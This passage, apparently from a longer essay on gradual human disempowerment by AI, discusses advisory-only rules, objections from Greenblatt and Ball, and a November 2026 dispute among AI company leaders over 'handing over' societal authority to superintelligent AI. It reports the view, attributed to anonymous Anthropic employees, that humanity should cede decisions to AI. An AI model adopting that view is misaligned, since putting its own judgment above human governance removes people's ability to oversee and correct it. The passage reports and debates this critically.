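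Advisory-only rules work against this process by keeping people necessary. The effect is small if the person only signs off on decisions, like the Cigna doctors who spent about a second on each refusal. People in such jobs stay employed but have little influence, and a competitor without the rule can do the same work more cheaply.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make AI systems do what their users intend. People would then have capable advisers of their own, who could warn them that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that a group can reach an outcome none of its members wanted. An adviser might correctly tell a company's owner that delegating more is bad for society but that refusing would bankrupt the company. Greenblatt's objection is stronger if people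 can use the same advisers to agree on rules that bind everyone.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a different reason for doubt in a lecture at Harvard. He said that someone told five or ten years ago about today's AI would have predicted much higher unemployment and much more human disempowerment than there is. This is fair evidence against the fastest predictions, but unemployment may be a late sign of disempowerment. Workers can keep their jobs while their decisions increasingly follow a system's output, as the Polish clerks' did. The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball conceded people might have to abandon much of liberal thought if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

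### The November 2026 dispute

Ball mainly argued against the belief that control by AI is inevitable. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, he asks how people can keep control of their institutions. A week earlier, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI company who could not see "any other option" than control by AI once superintelligence arrived. The employee did not want this, but feared extinction more.

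The argument became a public dispute between companies on 25 November. Relying on anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people, it becomes irrational or even unethical not to let it decide. Anthropic responded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

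Rivals had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

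Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills reports that Amodei distinguished governing, which he would not hand to AI, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more autonomy could save many lives. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

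The leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. The leaders' companies also all build systems that do more and more work unaided.

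Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the cases that advisory-only rules usually cover. Deciding whether to jail a defendant, for example, is both a task and part of governing. The Straits Times notes that Amodei had told The New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" cases. TCAS shows that this can be right, but the conditions that justified relying on TCAS do not hold for a nuclear launch, which is at least as life-critical.

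Critics doubt that the companies' assurances amount to a plan. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's denial matches his earlier public statements, but considers every alternative except not building superintelligent AI to be worse than a handover or too unstable to last. If that is right, an advisory limit would be temporary at best.

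AI development may be the earliest test of an advisory limit. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and Amodei wrote that the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". He did not say how much autonomy would be safe. McKee proposes that AI companies name a person responsible for each consequential decision and publish how long they spend building a system and how long they spend checking it. Outsiders could then see whether the people who approve each new model still have time to find reasons to reject it.
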